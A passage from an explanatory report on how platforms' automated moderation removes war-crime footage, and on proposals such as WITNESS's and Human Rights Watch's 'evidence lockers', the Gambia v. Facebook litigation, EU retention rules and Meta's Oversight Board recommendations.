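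That June, YouTube removed the videos of Baraa Razzouk, the student journalist in Idlib. It restored them after a reporter's inquiry and admitted a mistake, according to the Taipei Times, but did not say whether a person had reviewed them, so the case does not prove that software acted alone. So many removals could have ended his channel under YouTube's usual penalties, and the promise about strikes may have prevented that.

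Yahya Daoud, who worked for the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, had used Facebook since 2011 to record his life in the war. In May 2020 he posted a photograph of a woman killed in the 2012 Houla massacre, and by the end of the month Facebook had removed his account. His appeal through Facebook's automated system failed, and the company did not answer a reporter's questions. Syrian Archive could not measure how common such losses were, because Facebook restricted outside researchers' access to its data.

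### What platforms have to disclose in 2026

Users in the EU have gained most on notice and appeal. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, which has applied in full since February 2024, a platform that removes a post must tell the user why and whether it used automated tools. Users can complain, and the platform may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. But the Act covers services offered to people in the EU, so an uploader in Idlib probably could not rely on it.

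The Act also requires platforms above a certain size to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must give the accuracy figures for each official language of the member states and pay for an independent audit every year. Arabic is not one of those languages, so a platform can comply without publishing its accuracy figure for Arabic, the one Syrian Archive would most like to see. The auditors check whether a company obeys the Act, which is narrower than WITNESS's demand, and the public still cannot see the training data.

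In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, volunteered an estimate that one or two in every ten of its removals the month before might have been mistakes. It announced that it would rely more on user reports for minor violations but keep automated detection for serious ones, including terrorism. War footage therefore remained subject to automated detection. In a study for the Dutch government, ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, described a wider concern that technology companies are investing heavily in automated detection while cutting human moderators.

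Affected communities have advisory seats and working groups but little power over decisions. In January 2026, FRA reported that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny, much as Kayyali had told the Christchurch Call leaders in 2019. FRA relied mainly on interviews with 62 officials, company staff and outside experts, so it could not measure how widespread the pattern is. Authorities issued their first removal orders only in 2023, and when FRA held the interviews in late 2024, hardly anyone could yet say how well the regulation's remedies worked. The European Commission scheduled an evaluation of the regulation for 2026.

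## The evidence locker proposal

Even with better software and fairer appeals, platforms would still remove some useful videos. The films that helped convict Haisam Omar Sakhanh in Stockholm were rebel propaganda, and YouTube could have deleted them without making a mistake. WITNESS proposed evidence lockers partly for such cases. The platform would take the video down, but a secure archive would keep a copy for people with a legitimate reason to see it.

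### What WITNESS proposed

WITNESS described the idea in two texts in January 2021. In *Written evidence (FEO0070)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry into freedom of expression online, it wanted lockers for footage that platforms remove "both correctly and incorrectly" under their rules on terrorism and graphic violence. In a blog post, WITNESS (2021) used the term for any secure archive or file-sharing system, public or not, that saves important human rights content. In a letter of April 2020, WITNESS had asked companies to keep what they removed during the pandemic, and a locker would make that arrangement permanent.

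The blog post highlights videos filmed by perpetrators such as ISIS. Platforms quickly remove many of these for breaking their rules, and some uploaders delete their own when they realise the footage incriminates them. The submission to the Lords covers only what platforms remove, so a locker built to that description would miss videos that perpetrators delete themselves. The blog post refers less specifically to any documentation of a crisis that people share online.

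WITNESS left open what the lockers should hold, who should have access and how long they should keep the data, though it did not want access limited to the big human rights and justice organisations. It also suggested using the lockers to check moderation software. An auditor could estimate how many removals were wrong by taking a random sample of everything a platform had removed as terrorist content. This works only if the locker keeps everything in that category, because a sample of videos chosen for looking like evidence would not represent the platform's decisions.

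WITNESS promised fuller proposals within weeks. Human Rights Watch had published a more detailed design the previous September, and an account of how hard it was to get a removed post back.

### Who can obtain a removed video

When Facebook removes a video of soldiers shooting prisoners, it keeps the file for a time, but outsiders cannot easily tell how long. Facebook told Human Rights Watch in August 2020 that the law limited how long it could keep removed content, that the limit depended on the type of violation, and that police could ask it to keep content longer. Human Rights Watch knew of posts that Facebook had kept for much longer than the 90 days in its published policy on police requests. YouTube once restored a video two years after taking it down.

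A national prosecutor can usually get a removed video with a warrant or court order, but has to know that it exists. A European police officer who investigated war crimes told Human Rights Watch that missing posts had become "a daily part" of the job. When people see a post before it disappears, someone almost always mentions it online, and the officer can then ask the company for it. Investigators have no such mentions to follow when a video is removed before anyone sees it.

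Investigators at the International Criminal Court (ICC) or the United Nations have no power to issue warrants to American companies. One UN investigator said the companies' law enforcement contacts had to decline investigators' requests because no court order supported them. The ICC has instead asked police in a member country to obtain the order, which depends on finding a country willing to help.

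In May 2020 Human Rights Watch sent Facebook, Google and Twitter links to the 619 missing posts that its reports had cited, and asked for access to them. Google had not replied by the time Human Rights Watch published its findings, and Facebook left most of the questions unanswered. Twitter refused, citing the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 American law that bars online services from disclosing the contents of users' communications unless an exception applies. Twitter explained that American police can use a warrant, but that the law has no equivalent for anyone who cannot obtain one. Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which a company had given a removed post to a journalist or an independent group without putting it back online.

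Groups such as Syrian Archive copy posts before platforms remove them, but their software can only copy a post that has a public web address. When a filter matches a new upload to a known hash and blocks it, the video never gets a public address, and only the company has had a copy. Other videos are online too briefly for anyone to find them. In the first quarter of 2020, software flagged 93.4% of the 6.1 million videos YouTube removed, and about half of those, roughly 2.8 million, disappeared before any user had watched them. Many were spam, and nobody outside YouTube can say how many showed a war. A locker could save such videos only if the company supplied them.

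### The dispute over Facebook's Myanmar records

Myanmar's army drove more than 740,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh in 2017. The next year Facebook removed almost 500 pages, many of them covertly linked to the military, but kept copies. In June 2020 The Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice, asked an American court to order Facebook to hand over the material.

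The dispute was about the meaning of "backup". The Stored Communications Act protects messages that a service stores "for purposes of backup protection", and The Gambia argued that a copy cannot be a backup once the original is gone. In September 2021, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui agreed and ordered Facebook to release much of the content. He also wrote that "an update to the SCA is sorely needed", according to the American Society of International Law.

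Boasberg (2021), the district judge who reviewed the order in *Republic of The Gambia v. Facebook, Inc*, disagreed. He reasoned that a backup is a copy kept in case of loss, whether or not the original survives. Facebook routinely keeps removed accounts in case their owners win an appeal. He added that if deletion ended the law's protection, a company could close any account and give its private messages to a government or anyone else who wanted them.

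That last argument is strong and matters to the people WITNESS works with. YouTube and Facebook have mistakenly closed many activists' accounts. The rule that stopped The Gambia from obtaining Myanmar officers' messages also protects the messages of a Syrian activist whose account Facebook has wrongly closed.

The Gambia tried again, arguing that foreign officials and people who had broken Facebook's rules were not "users" whom the Act protects. Boasberg (2022) rejected both arguments in *Republic of the Gambia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

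However, the rulings covered only private pages and messages. Facebook had already agreed to produce posts that had been public, so the judge did not have to decide whether the Act protects those too. Most of the Syrian footage was public, and so were the tweets that Twitter had refused to give Human Rights Watch. Facebook's agreement suggests that Twitter may have read the law too strictly, although a company may face less legal risk when it responds to a state's court application than to a charity's letter.

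Facebook also gave about 1.5 million pages of documents to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence for prosecutors, and kept some of the content at the UN body's request. This was close to a working evidence locker, but Facebook ran it and decided what to keep and whom to help. The company acted after widespread criticism of its part in the violence.

### Designs for an independent archive

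Human Rights Watch wanted to take those decisions away from the companies. It proposed an independent, non-governmental archive that would receive what platforms remove as terrorist content. The archive would also receive other removed material that could be evidence of serious crimes, including covert propaganda accounts like those in Myanmar. It would work like a research library with restricted access. Police, international investigators, journalists, academics and human rights groups, including local ones, could apply to use it.

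Human Rights Watch based the design partly on the American system for images of child sexual abuse. A company that finds such an image must take it down, keep it for a limited period, and send a copy with the user's details to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC, a private charity with a legal right to hold the images indefinitely, alerts the police. Human Rights Watch left out the automatic alerts and the legal tie to one government.

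The comparison is useful for storage and for staff welfare, where NCMEC has run a programme since 1999 to help employees cope with what they see. It is weaker in other respects. Child abuse images are illegal whoever posts them, while the status of a war video depends on its context. Even with the simpler test, a child protection worker told Human Rights Watch, NCMEC had sometimes listed lawful images and even wrongly reported people to the police. If a war archive sent automatic alerts, a relative who reposted an execution video to identify the dead might come under suspicion, so Human Rights Watch was right to leave such alerts out. The law also compels companies to send material to NCMEC, but they have no such duty for war footage.

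Other archives of removed content have different aims. In 2020 Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed project, was building a collection of verified terrorist material to warn small platforms about posts on their sites and help train better classifiers. The collection was not intended for prosecutors.

The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, which had campaigned for lockers alongside WITNESS, compared the strengths and weaknesses of five archive models in its report *Digital Lockers*. In May 2022, Thompson interviewed Alexa Koenig, the center's executive director, for *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence*. Koenig said that three years earlier people had wanted one big collection open to everyone. She now thought that different uses needed different archives: a public one for history and memory, a secure one for legal evidence,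 and one for social scientists studying platforms and propaganda. Separate archives would settle some of the arguments about access, though somebody would still have to sort the films. A film of a bombed street could go in the public archive, while a film of a prisoner under torture stayed in the legal one.

Another option is a standing international investigative mechanism, which White proposes in *Closing cases with open-source* to help international courts use this kind of evidence. The UN created its mechanism for Syria only in December 2016, more than five years into the war, whereas a permanent body could start collecting evidence as soon as a war began.

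### Privacy, custody and the choice of what to keep

Any of these archives would hold images of people who never agreed to be in them, including prisoners, the wounded and bystanders. Koenig said lawyers hated the idea of opening a repository to everyone because some of the information "could really get people killed". The uploader may not want a copy kept either. For example, a witness who posted a video in anger may be relieved when YouTube removes it. A locker would keep the video without the uploader's consent, which would often be impossible to get because many uploaders are dead, in prison or out of reach.

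Human Rights Watch proposed accrediting users, auditing the archive, and providing for notice and appeals. It also cited Guatemala's 2005 decision, made after national consultations, to open its old police archive, including the names and photographs of people arrested between 1881 and 1997. Kate Doyle, an analyst at the National Security Archive, an American research group, argued that privacy can give way to a society's right to know its own history. The example supports keeping such records more than it supports opening them quickly. Many of the Guatemalan files were decades old, while a video from a current war can reveal a witness's identity to the people it implicates.

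Governments might also demand access. D'Alessandra and Sutherland, in *The Promise and Challenges of New Actors and New Technologies*, point out that states can use search and seizure orders to obtain material from private companies, whereas UN archives are legally "inviolable". A charity's archive would have no such immunity, which is a weakness in the Human Rights Watch design. Human Rights Watch proposed basing the archive in a country where it could work without government interference, but a later government could still interfere.

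A UN archive is politically vulnerable. In the Security Council, Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. The UN's evidence mechanisms for Syria and Myanmar were less exposed to that risk because they were set up by the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council, where no state has a veto.

Contributors to The Conversation proposed replacing the central archive with a network of many computers, to which witnesses would upload files anonymously. A blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter) would prove when each file arrived. No government could shut the network down or seize the only copy. But nobody could delete a file, not even a witness who uploaded it and later recognised a neighbour's face in the background. The system also relies on people choosing to use it, and Syrians chose YouTube because it was free and had an audience.

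Courts need to know where a video came from and whether anyone has altered it. Judges at the International Criminal Court told Koenig that they would like to receive material directly from the company, with the original upload data intact. An independent archive adds another party that handles the material before it reaches the court. This seems manageable if the company sends a hash with each file, because anyone can then check that the copy has not changed. European police already do something similar when they save web pages. A hash cannot show that a video was genuine when somebody uploaded it, so investigators would still have to verify it.

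Choosing what to keep is harder. Koenig suggested setting a period and a territory, and having companies keep whatever their software removes within those limits. In the invented example from earlier, the classifier flagged 9,500 propaganda videos and 19,800 harmless ones. A locker could take all 29,300 without anyone deciding at the time which were evidence. At an assumed 50 megabytes each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But someone would still have to choose the territory, and a little-reported conflict could easily be left out.

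Most of the cost would therefore be staff. Verifying videos is slow, as Syrian Archive had found, and staff would also have to vet applicants and protect the files from hackers. Koenig suggested that social media companies and large governments fund a permanent endowment. Those governments' soldiers might appear in the footage, so donors should have no say over what the archive keeps.

### The EU's six-month rule

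The EU regulation on terrorist content that WITNESS opposed in 2019 also requires platforms to keep the content they remove. Human Rights Watch, which found much of the draft "deeply troubling", thought this requirement might push companies towards an independent archive.

The European Union set the period at six months in the final text. Platforms must also keep related data that would otherwise be lost, which can include the account holder's identity, log-in times and internet address. Swedish investigators needed similar records in the Sakhanh case. The same data could expose an activist. The regulation allows its use only for reviewing the removal and for preventing or prosecuting terrorist offences.

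Investigating war crimes is not one of those purposes. A film of ISIS members killing prisoners might qualify because the killing could also be a terrorist offence, but a film of a government air strike on a hospital probably would not. The duty applies when a platform removes content under a removal order, or under measures it must take because an authority has found it exposed to terrorist content. It does not cover removals made only under a platform's own rules, such as YouTube's in 2017. Journalists and human rights groups get no access.

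Six months is also short for a war crimes case. Sakhanh took part in the execution in May 2012, and the Swedish authorities began investigating him in 2016. A court or authority can extend the period only while somebody is contesting the removal, so police who want the material for a prosecution must secure it within the six months. According to FRA, the European Commission can attach legislative proposals to the evaluation it scheduled for 2026. The evaluation is therefore a good opportunity to ask the Commission to lengthen the period and add war crimes to the list.

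### Promises from Meta

In May 2022, three months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, four members of the US Congress asked the heads of Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube to create an archive of war crimes evidence. Their letter had no legal force. When asked why no evidence locker existed yet, Koenig first pointed out that companies have no legal obligation to collect such material.

Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, has put more specific pressure on the company. In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the Board recommended preserving evidence of atrocities. In June 2023, it ruled on a video of soldiers, probably Azerbaijani, beating and mocking men who appeared to be Armenian prisoners of war. Meta had left the video up behind a warning screen because human rights groups were using such footage as evidence.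 The Board agreed with leaving it up, and recommended a protocol for preserving evidence of serious crimes and sharing it with the authorities.

A warning screen keeps a video at its original address, where anyone can copy it. Just Security's *Meta's Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability* listed other measures short of removal, such as showing a video only to people who have its exact address. That would suit an archivist, but an ISIS recruiter could also share the address, so lockers would still be needed for the worst material.

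Meta replied that August that it would implement the recommendation "in part". In *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023), the company committed to a consistent approach to retaining potential evidence of atrocities, possibly storing it for longer, and said this work was in its "final stages". It was much more cautious about sharing the evidence, citing legal and privacy obstacles to any new route for disclosure and offering nothing to journalists or human rights groups.

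The Board had also asked Meta to publish the protocol. Meta planned to brief the Board in confidence and said only that it would look for opportunities to tell the public more. Investigators who cannot read the protocol do not know which videos Meta is keeping or how long they have to request them.
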